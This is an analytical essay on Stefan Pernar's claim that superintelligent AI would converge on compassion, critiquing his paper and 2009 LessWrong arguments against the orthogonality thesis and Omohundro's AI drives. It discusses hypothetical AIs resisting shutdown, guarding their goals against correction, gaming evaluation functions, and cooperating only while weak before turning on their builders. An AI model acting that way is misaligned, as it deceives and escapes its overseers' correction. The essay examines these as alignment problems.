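# Stefan Pernar's argument that superintelligent AI would converge on compassion

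## Stefan Pernar, the SL4 list and the question in dispute

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a much more intelligent mind would also be morally better. In the late 1990s, a small group of technologists who expected such minds to exist within their lifetimes took up the question again, mostly on internet mailing lists. It had practical consequences for them. If goodness comes with intelligence, the builders of an advanced AI can concentrate on making it intelligent; otherwise, someone has to work out what the AI should aim for, and how to make it aim for that, before anyone switches it on.

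Stefan Pernar, a corporate security director at Siemens in Beijing and the author of the novel *Jame5*, joined the argument around 2007. He argued that natural selection supplies an objective standard of goodness, one that applies regardless of what anyone wants or believes, and that advanced AI should or would follow it. At first he thought that people would have to build a benevolent goal into the AI, but by 2009 he thought that a sufficiently rational AI would adopt compassion by itself.

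### Intelligence and goals

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, coined the term "Friendly AI" for an AI designed so that its actions benefit people. His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is a long attempt to describe that design.

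Both sides of the dispute usually describe an AI's aims with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes according to what the agent is trying to achieve. For each available action, the agent multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then takes the action with the highest total. The procedure doesn't check whether the scores are good. A better reasoner estimates the probabilities more accurately and thinks of more actions, but it uses the same scores.

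An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves some other goal. Kindness can be either. JoshuaFox (2012) points out in *Benevolence* that cooperation is useful for many purposes, so an AI might treat people well even if nobody had made their welfare one of its final goals. Such an AI has a reason to be kind only while kindness serves the final goals it does have.

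The stock illustration is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has no ill will toward people. It seeks raw material and resists being switched off because both help it make more paperclips, and more intelligence makes it better at this.

Anyone who finds this example coherent already accepts something like the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible minds scattered nearly everywhere between them. Bostrom thought people resist the idea because they judge by the only minds they have met. Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were almost identical,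 and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of minds that could exist. Many of the people who argued with Pernar in 2007 plainly held Bostrom's view, though it did not yet have that name.

The opposing position, the convergence claim, holds that sufficiently intelligent or rational minds end up with the same moral values. J. Storrs Hall defended a version of it in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of the book *Beyond AI*. He argued that humans have grown morally better because they have grown smarter, and that machines free of humanity's animal inheritance can improve further in the same way.

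The two positions conflict less often than their supporters suppose. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so someone could accept it and still think that most of the AIs people build, or most of those that survive a long competition with each other, will be kind. The positions contradict each other only if the convergence claim covers every mind above some threshold of rationality, whatever its history.

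It also helps to ask what a defender of convergence is relying on, because three different claims tend to travel together:

- A moral truth exists.
- A rational mind would discover it.
- A mind that had discovered it would act on it.

None of these follows from the one before. There might be moral truths that no amount of reasoning can reach, and a paperclip maximizer might know every moral truth and use that knowledge to make paperclips. A believer in orthogonality can therefore accept that morality is real and need only deny that knowing about it is enough to motivate every mind. Yudkowsky made this explicit in a short summary of his views that Econlib (2016) reproduced, where one of the phrases for the thesis is "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the doctrine that judging an act right already involves having some motive to do it.

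The convergence claim does not require moral truth of the usual kind. The economist Scott Sumner has more recently defended a link between intelligence and ethics, and a critic who answered him in *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025) observed that his analysis follows Richard Rorty, a philosopher who rejected standard moral realism. Minds might also come to share values because selection removed the minds that lacked them. Much of the difficulty in reading Pernar is working out, at each point, whether he means that selection would produce a value or that reason would reveal it.

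### The SL4 and AGI lists

Yudkowsky founded the SL4 list in 2000. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale for ranking visions of the future by how startling people found them. Level three included human-level AI, and level four covered superintelligence and the upheaval after it, which members called the Singularity. They used the scale to keep discussions on topic. In October 2004, Bostrom announced a paper on the future of human evolution to the list. In the discussion that followed, for example, Michael Wilson (2004) dismissed the legal consequences of AI as "an SL3- topic", since he thought no legal system would survive a Singularity in recognizable form. The computer scientist Wei Dai wrote on SL4 from 2002 to 2008, according to a *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*.

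Ben Goertzel, who was building a system called Novamente, ran the AGI list. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can work on any kind of problem. Discussion there stayed closer to engineering than on SL4. In a thread on friendliness toward humans, Heflin (2003) conceded that an AI could game any evaluation function modelled on human social systems, and suggested developing such functions in quarantined virtual worlds. The two lists overlapped. For example, Yudkowsky's (2006) reply to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard about a draft chapter on AI risk went to SL4, the AGI list and two transhumanist lists.

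Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed about method. Goertzel was not convinced that a systematic theory of AI morality was necessary, or even possible yet, and expected to learn what he needed by experimenting with working systems. Yudkowsky answered that experiments could mislead. He gave the example of a programmer who builds a purely selfish AI, believing that enlightened self-interest leads to cooperation. While the AI is weak, it cooperates because the programmer controls it, and every observation seems to confirm the theory. The programmer discovers the mistake only once the AI is strong enough not to need anyone.

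Goertzel later discussed goals with Luke Muehlhauser of the Singularity Institute in the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. He described intelligence as achieving complex goals in complex environments, and allowed that the goal might be to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He called this separation of goals from methods very useful, but then expressed doubts about it.

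People on SL4 argued a great deal about which goals to give an AI, and most assumed that somebody would have to supply them. In December 2007, at about the time Pernar was making his case, Freeman (2007), in *Compassion vs Respect*, was discussing with Joshua Fox how to write compassion and respect into an AI's utility function. Fox did not see why the two needed separate treatment, since each meant giving the AI a utility function that matched someone else's. Peter (2007), a sympathetic critic of Freeman's proposal, wanted in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect* to trust the AI's reasoning further than Freeman did, but only to find good subgoals, with the primary goals still set as human ones. A few months later Armstrong (2008), in *Chaining God*, proposed a chain of gradually lesser intelligences between a superintelligence and humanity. The AI would work out where a moral system would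 lead, and humans would judge whether they could accept the result.

Hibbard disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything else, but he shared this assumption and stated it most briefly. In the discussion of his *SIAI critique*, which he had sent to both lists, someone defended the Singularity Institute's guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values. Hibbard replied that "values can only be derived from values".

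There were dissenters before Pernar. In *Geddes's final hurrah*, Geddes (2005) tried to prove to the SL4 list that morality is objective, starting from the premise that the laws connecting thought to the brain must be the same for all sentient beings. The premise does not establish this, since two minds can obey the same laws of cognition and want opposite things. On the neighbouring Extropian list, Wallace (2007) rejected the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly AI as anthropomorphism, picturing machines as "metal men with human psychology". This objection also applies to convergence, because it is rather anthropomorphic to expect an AI to grow kinder as it grows wiser.

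Yudkowsky had once expected a superintelligence to find the right values unaided. In the late 1990s he reasoned that if anything really is right, a mind far above the human level would see it and do it. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls believing that the Singularity would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". By 2001 he had begun to treat friendliness as a design problem, but by his own account he still did not feel that failure could happen. He dates the break to late 2002, when a new understanding of optimization led him to re-examine his 1997 AI proposals and see what they would have done. A powerful optimizer steers toward whatever target it has, and people would welcome only a very small fraction of the possible targets. Yudkowsky's change of mind is not evidence against convergence, but he saw his belief in a similar argument as his own worst mistake, which helps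 explain why such arguments met with little patience on the list he founded.

### Pernar's writings and their dates

*Jame5* came first, or at least the thinking behind it did. Pernar said in 2009 that he had spent two years writing the novel before he reached his "initial insight", and two more refining and expanding the theory, which puts the book at about 2007. He described the universality of compassion as something the insight eventually led to, so the 2009 claim may not have been in the novel in its finished form. The rest of the sequence runs as follows:

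- About 2007: Pernar begins arguing on the SL4 and AGI lists, and sends the AGI list a paper, "Benevolence – a Materialist Philosophy of Goodness".
- Late 2008: he comes across Karen Armstrong's *The Great Transformation*, a history of religious traditions, and takes it as confirmation that compassion is central to all the major ones.
- 2009: he sets out his views on a blog about "rational morality" and defends them on LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had launched that year.
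- 2012: Bostrom names the orthogonality thesis.
- 2013: Pernar returns to the subject in an essay, with evidence that selection would favour compassionate AI.

Pernar's *Benevolence* is undated, but 2007 is the most likely year. The newest work in its reference list is a 2006 book by Goertzel, so Pernar cannot have finished the paper before then. He attached it to message 7,188 in the AGI list's archive, where Heflin's message of January 2003 is number 456. The gap between those numbers shows that the messages were several years apart, but doesn't fix the year. The 2007 estimate also relies on Pernar's own account of when he developed the theory.

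The order of the paper and the 2009 posts matters because they support different policies. In the paper, Pernar warns that an AI with the goal "do good" might increase its own fitness and do ruinous harm to everyone else, and he proposes a safer goal for its builders to install. On that practical point, his view was close to that of the SL4 regulars. He even cites Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly.

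### The word "attractor"

The phrase "universal moral attractor" fits Pernar's idea but appears to come from Tim Tyler, another participant in the 2009 exchange on LessWrong. In the study of dynamic systems, an attractor is a state toward which a system moves from many different starting points. Tyler took universal values to be those the universe will converge on once living things have filled most of it. He proposed a test in which evolution would be rerun. If similar moralities emerged each time, the believers in objective morality would have won the argument.

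Yudkowsky asked why a physical fact of that kind should affect what anyone ought to do. He imagined that nearly every species except humans would rather spend eternity in passive bliss under the care of machines. He granted that this would be an attractor, but said it might be only a sad truth about alien psychology. Tyler replied that it would be a fact about morality in that world, if morality means what creatures value.

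Pernar quoted the phrase and answered with his own formula, "that is good which increases fitness". He usually described compassion as "a universal rational moral value", which differs in substance from Tyler's attractor. The attractor describes where populations end up over a long history, whereas Pernar was by then making a claim about what a single mind would recognize if it reasoned well enough. Mark Waser, another defender of convergence, did adopt the attractor image. His *SIAI, Yudkowsky, Friendly AI, CEV, and Morality* (2010) describes human morality as "evolving down the attractor" toward cooperation.

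## The paper: goodness as what survives natural selection

In "Benevolence", Pernar expects a self-improving artificial general intelligence (SIAGI) sometime this century and thinks it could make human life much better or much worse. Everyone would choose a future that seems better to them, but people in a "shared, persistent reality" cannot all have the one they want. Disagreements about how to live and how to divide resources have caused many wars, and a SIAGI could become a weapon in a future war. Pernar therefore looks to natural selection for a definition of benevolence that favours no party, so that builders can make it the machine's overriding goal.

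The paper's three main parts are titled "Good is what is Left", "Good is what is Human" and "Good is what Increases Human Fitness". The meaning of "good" changes from one title to the next, and most of the paper's difficulties come from those changes. Pernar also uses "fitness" more loosely than biologists do. They mean success in leaving descendants, while he means the capacity to go on existing under selection, so a belief or a machine can also be fit.

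### From the taste of food to the sorting of beliefs

Pernar argues that food tastes good to people because of natural selection, and that goodness is not a prior property of the food. Some of our ancestors enjoyed overeating when they had the chance, and their reserves carried them through the winter after a poor harvest. Those who did not enjoy it died without leaving descendants. Pernar thinks that everything people call good is, like this enjoyment, what remained after selection.

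This is a reasonable explanation of why food tastes good, but it does not settle whether anyone should act on the taste. Someone surrounded by cheap food has inherited the same appetite and may do better to resist it. Pernar could accept this, because he regards the traits of every living individual as a "best guess" that selection has yet to test. A child's existence shows only that its parents were fit.

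To get from appetite to morality, Pernar borrows the theory of metasystem transitions from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin's book *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). A metasystem transition is the appearance of a new level of control over parts that used to act independently. When single cells combined into animals, for example, a new system coordinated them, and the animal could do things no cell could do alone. Turchin listed the transitions that led to human culture, and Pernar revised the upper end of the list.

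| Level | Turchin | Pernar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement | Movement |
| 1 | Simple reflex | Simple reflex |
| 2 | Complex reflex | Complex reflex |
| 3 | Associative learning | Associative learning |
| 4 | Human thinking | Imagination |
| 5 | Culture | Human thinking |
| 6 | | Beliefs |
| 7 | | Charisma or science |

Each level controls the one before it. Associative learning, for instance, lets an animal acquire new reflexes during its own life, where previously its descendants had to wait for a lucky mutation. Turchin went straight from there to human thought, but Pernar found the jump too large. He inserted imagination, which lets an animal learn a skill before it needs it, a benefit he credits to Turchin's chapter on play. Thinking then becomes the control of imagination. Pernar also replaced culture with beliefs, because ideologies, scientific insights, biases and misunderstandings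 steer people's thoughts too. At the top he put charisma and, "to a lesser degree", science, as what controls beliefs.

The extra steps make the sequence more gradual, but the argument about goodness hardly depends on them. It needs only two claims, that beliefs direct what people think and that selection acts on beliefs, and a list of control levels doesn't establish the second. The top level is also an odd pairing, because a charismatic preacher can spread almost any belief, whereas scientists try to discard false ones. If a belief spreads mainly through charisma, it may last for reasons that have little to do with whether it helps anyone to live.

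Pernar next argues that the content of beliefs is arbitrary. People would hold different beliefs if they had grown up in another century or culture, so humans seem to have a built-in ability to believe practically anything. Selection then removes the unfit beliefs. The beliefs people call virtue and vice are just those that have not gone extinct yet.

This conclusion is too hasty. People do hold very different beliefs, but children everywhere learn that fire burns, and they learn it because it is true. A belief can also spread while leaving its believers with fewer descendants. Monastic orders, for example, have kept up the ideal of celibacy for centuries by recruiting from outside. Pernar uses "fitness" loosely enough to cover both the survival of an idea and the reproduction of the people who hold it, and he gives no rule for choosing between them when they conflict.

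He accepts the awkward consequence that humans are not necessarily fitter than cockroaches. In a nuclear war, a high tolerance for radiation might prove more useful than opposable thumbs and a large brain.

### An AI that pursues fitness

Pernar argues that any SIAGI would have to give high priority to its own fitness, because one that did not would eventually be replaced by one that did. If its builders gave it the goal "do good", it could take this to mean "increase fitness" and start converting all the matter and energy it could reach into computronium, a hypothetical material with the greatest computing power matter can have.

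The AI follows Pernar's own definition of goodness without being kind, and it destroys everyone else in the process. If the paper claims that advanced minds converge on anything, it is fitness. Pernar does not suggest that the AI would discover compassion, and if he had believed it would, he would not have needed to propose a different goal.

The obvious fix, "do good toward humanity", fails for a similar reason. An AI might take it to mean "increase the fitness of humanity" and turn the solar system into computing hardware anyway, to protect people from AIs that aliens might have built.

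Pernar's solution is to tell the AI that "good is what is human" or, in his more useful version, to "treat individual humans as if they were maximally fit". The AI should not test people's fitness or try to improve it. This protects people, but it doesn't follow from defining good as what survives natural selection, because cockroaches would qualify equally under that definition. Humans get the exemption because they are writing the goal.

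### Bliss, growth and merger

The remedy relies on a theory of suffering. Pernar divides the history of the universe into four phases: matter before life, living things that adapt passively, animals that move and react, and humans who change their surroundings with tools. Animals that could react acquired an increasingly detailed model of their best state, such as being well fed, safe and able to reproduce. Genes carry this model, and in animals that learn, so do memes, the ideas and habits that one mind picks up from another. An animal feels well near its best state and suffers when it moves away from that state. Suffering therefore signals conditions that once made some ancestor less likely to pass on its genes.

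A sufficiently capable AI could remove whatever sets off the alarm. It would read all of a person's genes and memes and build an environment in which every one of them was arguably as fit as possible. For a short-sighted man who is afraid of crowds, the AI would leave his eyes and his fear alone and give him a world where neither mattered. He would never learn that he had shortcomings, and Pernar expects him to be permanently blissful. If everyone had their own such world, the conflicts that worried Pernar at the start would presumably end too, because people would no longer have to share one.

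It would not work equally well for everyone. A man whose body craves sugar and rest but whose religion praises fasting has two models of his best state, and no environment puts him at the centre of both.

Pernar is more concerned that people without any selection pressure could not grow. They would know this, and that knowledge would be the only suffering left. The AI could remove even that by making them believe they were growing, but Pernar uses Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition to rule this out. Yudkowsky distinguished what people ask for from what they want. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in one sense Fred wants box B. Likewise, someone who wants to grow would presumably reject an illusion of growth if they knew it was one.

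In the abstract, Pernar promises to honour the extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole. In the argument itself, however, he refers to an individual's extrapolated volition and uses it only to forbid one kind of deception.

Since some suffering will remain, Pernar wants it to produce growth. Goertzel had described growth as an increase in the complexity of patterns, without specifying what people should grow toward. Pernar says they should grow toward fitness, and he offers two schemes. Let *D* be the suffering that a person feels in the blissful world from being unable to grow. In the cautious scheme, the AI allows suffering up to *D*, but only where it produces growth, so the person suffers no more than before and also grows. In the more ambitious scheme, the AI allows any amount of suffering *S*, as long as the person receives a reward *R* with *R* ≥ *S*. If *D* is 10, the cautious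 scheme allows at most 10, while the ambitious one allows 1,000 if the reward is at least 1,000. Pernar has no unit for measuring suffering or reward. He also assumes that enough pleasure cancels out any amount of agony, which many people would deny.

Growth ends with the person merging into the AI. The AI gradually brings back the selection pressures it had suspended, until they act on the person in full. By then the AI has put far more effort into its own fitness than the person has, and is the fittest thing known, so a person whose goal is to become fitter will want to become part of it. Pernar admits that this does "not sound appealing from a human perspective", though he calls it the logical conclusion and compares it to Buddhist Nirvana. He softens it by making growth optional, an idea he takes from Goertzel. That helps a good deal, because nobody who wants to stay human has to merge.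 But he also concedes by this that some people may reasonably not want to maximize their fitness.

### The proposed goal and a case

Pernar ends with a goal for builders to install, which gives the AI three instructions:

- Minimize the suffering that people have not chosen.
- Where suffering is unavoidable, direct it towards growth.
- When people choose to suffer and it helps them grow, give them at least as much joy in return.

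Pernar defines suffering as a bad experience that corresponds to how far people feel they have moved from their own model of optimal fitness. Joy is a good experience that corresponds to how much closer they feel they are getting to it. Growth is an absolute increase in the individual's fitness, regardless of what the individual feels.

Suppose a woman signs up for a six-month course in mountain rescue. She spends much of it cold, tired and frightened, which counts as suffering because her genes favour warmth, rest and safety. She chose this and can leave, so the AI has no instruction to stop it. If she breaks an ankle, which she did not choose, the AI should prevent or relieve as much of the pain as it can and put the rest to some use, perhaps by having her learn to splint the fracture. When the course is over, the AI owes her at least as much joy as the suffering she went through, provided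 the course contributed to her growth.

But the course may well have made her less fit in the biological sense, because rescue work is dangerous and she might die at thirty without children. The goal would then guarantee her nothing, since it includes no instruction about suffering that people choose and that does not make them grow. Her training might save a whole village, but the definition refers only to her own fitness.

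The reward is also a problem because joy depends on how she feels about her progress, so the AI could satisfy the wording by stimulating her brain. Pernar ruled out illusory growth earlier in the paper but left that restriction out of the goal itself. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong argued that neither a single wish nor even coherent extrapolated volition would be enough to make an AI friendly. He was not discussing Pernar, but the mountain rescuer is a fair example of what can go wrong with a single wish.

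### Does survival establish goodness?

It is unclear how members of SL4 and the AGI list responded to the paper in 2007 and 2008, and none of the objections below comes from either list.

The most familiar objection is David Hume's, that we can't derive what ought to be from facts alone, without a premise about what ought to be. The first part of the paper shows, at most, that people call certain things good because calling them good helped their ancestors. In the third part, Pernar treats growth toward fitness as desirable, but he supports this only by referring back to the first part.

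The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* contrasts humans with imaginary agents who care purely about inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes they pass on. Such agents could eat because they had worked out that reproduction requires food, and would stop eating candy if it became harmful. Humans eat because they like the taste. Selection gave them that liking without also giving them a desire for fitness. An AI that interprets "do good" as "increase fitness" mistakes the cause of human values for their content.

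The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams made a similar point about nature in general. In *Reply to Comments on "Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective"*, he agreed with his commentators that people must make an "unremitting effort" to extend their sympathy to others. But he rejected the idea, which he found in all of them except Sarah Hrdy, that evolution is "in some sense consistently good". Someone can value sympathy, and even think it evolved, without approving of the process that produced it.

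Pernar's own example is the best evidence against his definition. Once the AI has turned everything else into computing hardware, only the AI is left, so the outcome is good by the definition in the first part. Pernar treats it as a disaster to prevent. He is surely right, but he must be judging it by some other standard, which he never states.

Pernar could make the weaker claim that survival is evidence of goodness. A moral code that ruins the people who follow it tends to disappear, so honesty's long history may be slight evidence that it is good. But slavery also lasted for thousands of years, and we need a standard of goodness that doesn't come from survival to distinguish it from honesty.

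Others have tried to supply the missing premise. Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, argued that cultural selection expands what is valuable to an individual until it includes every other human, "at least in a certain respect". He made this the central premise of a theory of how people should act. His starting point is more promising than Pernar's because he begins with what is valuable to someone.

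Pernar answered Hume only in 2009, after his theory had changed. He said that two acts of will, the desire to exist and the desire to be rational, were enough to get around the problem. This gives a reason to anyone who has those desires. It also makes goodness depend on what an agent wants, which an objective standard was meant to avoid.

### Knowing what is fit

Even if goodness were fitness, people would need to know what is fit before they acted. Pernar writes that any notion of one belief being better than another "is speculation" until selection has taken place. But selection never ends. The dinosaurs would have looked like a great success 70 million years ago, but five million years later only the birds were left.

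Pernar's claim that "good is what is left" invites an old complaint about Darwinism, that "survival of the fittest" means only the survival of those that survive. A correspondent in Philosophy Now's *Letters* replied that the complaint is unfair to modern biology, and gave the example of sterile worker insects, whose fitness comes from helping to propagate genes rather than from their own survival or offspring. Biologists can therefore explain why a trait is fit without waiting to see who is left. Pernar could use the same defence, but he would have to replace "good is what is left" with "good is what is likely to last".

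That version would at least be usable, because an AI could estimate the chances that a belief or trait will last and act on the estimate. But the proposed goal still has a problem, because the AI is supposed to make people fitter while sheltering them from selection. In a world made to suit her, the mountain rescuer is already as fit as she can be. Her training makes her fitter only for some harsher world, and the AI has to guess which one.

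### Can an AI under selection shelter people from it?

Pernar thinks an AI would pursue fitness because it might misread the word "good" and because competition might leave it no alternative. Better wording can fix a misreading, but it doesn't remove the competition, since an AI that spends part of its resources on people should fall behind a rival that spends everything on itself.

Armstrong (2008), in *Slow-fast singularity*, described a world in which AIs smarter than humans improve slowly, but one of them might take off at any moment. The AIs best at accumulating power are also the most likely to take off, and a fully friendly AI would do worse in competition with them. Armstrong tentatively proposed a central AI with the authority to delete any of the others.

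Pernar has nothing of this kind. He assumes that the AI can look after people for as long as they need it and still end up as the fittest thing in existence. That might be possible if the AI had no serious rivals. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and an AI that controlled the rest could easily leave people that much. But an AI that secure is under no pressure to maximize its fitness, so the claim that *any* SIAGI must do so would be false. If the AI does have close rivals, the claim is more plausible, but it is harder for the AI to spare resources for people.

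*The Selfish Machine*, a reply to the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, disputes that selection must favour selfish AIs when intelligent planners are involved, even in a ruthless market. The paper accepts that AIs that went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *the selfish machine*, gives the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. A single AI that rewrites its own code is not obviously a population, so Pernar would need to explain where the variants come from and what removes the unfit ones.

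Other writers think that selection eventually overrides goals it does not favour. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares this to balancing a pencil on its point. A skilful person can keep it up for a long time, but eventually a puff of wind knocks it over, and it never rights itself. If goals behave the same way, this is a particular problem for Pernar's proposal, because an AI that treats every human as maximally fit has a goal that selection neither produced nor favours.

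## The later claim: a rational AI would adopt compassion by itself

By November 2009, Pernar no longer thought that anyone had to install a benevolent goal. He defended his new position in the comments on *Less Wrong Q&A with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a post inviting readers to submit questions for Yudkowsky to answer on video. The full case was spread over more than twenty posts on his blog. Commenters wanted it in one place, and he gave it to them in pieces, which fit together roughly as follows:

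1. Existence is preferable to non-existence.
2. A rational agent must be able to want its maxim, the principle it acts on, to be universal. The preference for existence must therefore include others.
3. The rational goal is therefore to "ensure continued co-existence".
4. Compassion is therefore a universal rational value, which any sufficiently rational mind will recognize.
5. A self-improving AI avoids counterfeit utility, a high score obtained without achieving what the utility function was meant to measure.
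6. An AI with an uncompassionate goal would therefore suspect that the goal was counterfeit, and reinterpret it.

Pernar described his summary as "brevity bordering on libel", so some of its gaps may come from compressing the argument. If the argument works, any AI intelligent enough to be dangerous will correct its own goal, so unfriendly AI "will not be a problem", as he put it. In the earlier paper, an AI with the goal "do good" might turn everyone into computing hardware.

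### From survival to co-existence

A commenter called Robin rejected the first two premises, arguing that a paperclip maximizer has no attachment to its own existence and would rather turn its components into paperclips. Pernar replied that any being with a goal has to exist at least long enough to achieve it. He is nearly right, because a machine that destroyed itself early would make few paperclips. But this makes survival only an instrumental goal. Once the machine has used up all the other metal within reach, it has no reason to spare its own body.

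The premise about universal maxims comes from Immanuel Kant, who tested principles by asking whether we could want everyone to follow them. Robin saw no reason for an AI to care about this test, since an effective paperclip maximizer would overpower anyone who disagreed with it. Pernar answered that a being trying to do what is objectively good has to want everyone else to follow its principles. That may be true, but a paperclip maximizer doesn't have that aim, and Pernar was supposed to show that every rational mind would acquire it.

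Even an agent that accepts Kant's test may not arrive at co-existence. If everyone adopts "I will secure my own survival", the rule becomes "everyone will secure their own survival". Two shipwrecked sailors can both follow that rule while fighting over a plank that holds only one. Pernar needs each sailor to care whether the other drowns, and a universal rule doesn't ensure that.

Pernar also argued that a utility function is irrational if pursuing it eventually leaves the agent unable to gain more utility, and co-existence seemed to him the only goal that avoids this. But "ensure my own continued existence" is just as open-ended and leaves everyone else out. It is also unclear why a rational goal has to be open-ended, since wanting to finish a novel isn't irrational just because the novel will one day be finished.

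Co-existence also falls far short of compassion. More than twenty billion chickens co-exist with humanity, most of them on farms that few people would call compassionate. One commenter found the formula vague and asked Pernar to work through some trolley problems, the standard puzzles about sacrificing one person to save several. On his blog, Pernar had written that a rational agent respects the utility functions of all other agents, however irrational, and makes the compromise that minimizes their opposition. Such a compromise favours agents that can oppose it, so it would not protect chickens, and it might not protect people from a superintelligence.

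### Who counts as sufficiently rational?

Adelene Dawner, another commenter, objected that compassion isn't universal even among humans. Pernar answered that his claim was about what sufficiently rational minds would recognize, and that people without compassion were not rational enough. He pointed out that psychiatrists call antisocial personality a disorder, and that the existence of blind people doesn't show that sight is useless.

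Someone replied by substituting Islam for compassion, arguing that any sufficiently rational mind will recognize it as the true religion and that those who don't are suffering from "Unbeliever Disorder". Pernar's defence works equally well for this claim. To show that his own claim is different, he would need a test of rationality that doesn't mention compassion. There is such a test for blindness, since a blind man can't read an eye chart, whatever he thinks of the value of sight. If a psychopath reasons well about probabilities, plans carefully and never contradicts himself, Pernar has to say what mistake the psychopath is making. Pernar's most likely answer is that people without compassion don't last in the long run, which is a prediction about natural selection.

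The first of Robin's two further objections was that no argument would persuade every possible mind. Pernar totally agreed, but said that the AIs people deliberately build are a small subset of possible minds. He said they would have a utility function and the ability to improve themselves, and that improving themselves would require them to be rational. Narrowing the claim this way is reasonable, but a self-improving paperclip maximizer also has both features.

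Robin's other objection was that a mind could accept the proof and still want what it wanted before. This was Hume's objection, and Pernar again relied on the desires to exist and to be rational. But those desires give an agent a reason to be kind to others only if the others can help or endanger it. Pernar conceded that his morality had little to offer anyone who lacked the two desires.

Pernar also argued that if values are relative, any values his critics gave an AI would be "utterly whimsical", and he asked why anyone should want an AI to have them. One commenter agreed that his own values were arbitrary, but said that biology could explain how he came by them and that he needed no further reason to act on them. Tim Tyler pointed out that an ordinary person might program an AI with their own preferences simply to get what they want. Pernar replied that this would make the AI moral only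 by circular logic. His worry about Friendly AI is fair, since other people would have to live with the machine, but it only gives us a reason to wish for an objective morality and isn't evidence that one exists.

Pernar wanted "unobjectionable" values. A commenter answered that no values are unobjectionable, because an agent that wants every atom for itself will object to the existence of anyone else who uses some. Pernar thought that the preference for existence would settle the matter, but the greedy agent also prefers to exist. To dismiss its objection, Pernar needs a standard that doesn't depend on what any agent wants, which is what his argument was meant to provide.

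### Counterfeit utility and goal preservation

Pernar relied on the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro to argue that a rational AI that recognized compassion as a universal value would also adopt it. In *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in 2008, Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AIs of any design will try to improve themselves, avoid harm and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. He also argued that almost all of them will protect their utility functions from modification and their measurements of utility from corruption. *A short critique of Omohundro's Basic AI Drives* lists preserving utility and preventing counterfeit utility as separate drives, and Pernar used only the second.

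Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, explained the problem of corrupted measurements with a chess-playing robot that counts its wins in a memory register. If its utility function is to maximise that number, the robot can stop playing chess and just increase the number directly. Omohundro compared this to rats with wires in their pleasure centres that constantly pressed a button, refusing food and sex. If the utility function instead refers to winning actual games, the robot gains nothing by changing the number and has a reason to keep the count accurate.

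A score is counterfeit, then, when it doesn't match the agent's existing goal. Winning at chess may be a pointless goal, but that doesn't make the score for winning counterfeit. A paperclip maximizer would get counterfeit utility by editing its tally or counting photographs of paperclips, and it would avoid both because neither makes any paperclips. Replacing its goal with co-existence would be a mistake for the same reason.

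Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that picks up the goal of burning books from a malicious arsonist. The agent would then actively work against its original goal, which is why AIs will guard their utility functions. A paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to resist adopting the compassion Pernar argues for.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar utility function that refers to itself, or might delete parts of its utility function to save memory. The third exception, which Omohundro credited to Carl Shulman, comes closest to supporting Pernar's claim. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so would harm it, and deter its opponents by showing them this desire. Similarly, an AI might give itself a real concern for others if they could inspect its code and would trade only with an AI that had such a concern. But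 it would make the change to serve its original goal, and would have no reason to extend the concern to anyone with nothing to trade.

Omohundro also expected AIs to clarify their goals, since their builders may have left those goals implicit in complicated code. This is the closest he came to the reinterpretation Pernar described. An AI that makes paperclips might well have to decide whether staples count as paperclips, but answering that question would not lead it to compassion.

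Omohundro's prediction is also open to doubt. It relies on a theorem that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5* observes that this doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become such a maximizer. An AI without a settled utility function might hold on to its goals less firmly. Its goals could then drift, but they could drift in any direction.

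### Counting paperclips

Suppose an AI scores outcomes by the number of paperclips. It expects to make 1,000 if it keeps its goal and 600 if it adopts the goal of co-existence, because it would then leave some of the metal for its neighbours. It therefore keeps its goal. It might have been very happy with co-existence and 600 paperclips if it had switched, but it makes the choice using its current goal, which counts only paperclips.

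Now suppose that the neighbours will fight any AI that takes all the metal, and that fighting would cut its output from 1,000 paperclips to 500. If sharing still yields 600, the AI will share without changing its goal. It cooperates because that makes more paperclips, and it will stop when that is no longer true.

That can happen well before the neighbours become harmless. If the AI puts the probability that they will fight at *p*, taking everything yields 1,000 − 500*p* paperclips on average, which is more than 600 whenever *p* is below 0.8. An AI that thought a war was 75% likely would still take the metal, because it would expect 625 paperclips.

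Pernar once said that compassion "will actually emerge as a sub goal", which fits this calculation rather well. But an AI has no reason to let an instrumental goal overrule the final goal it serves. Robin asked whether Pernar was assuming that the AI needed others' cooperation to get what it most wanted, and the result of the calculation above depends heavily on the answer.

### Should we hold the values most minds would reach?

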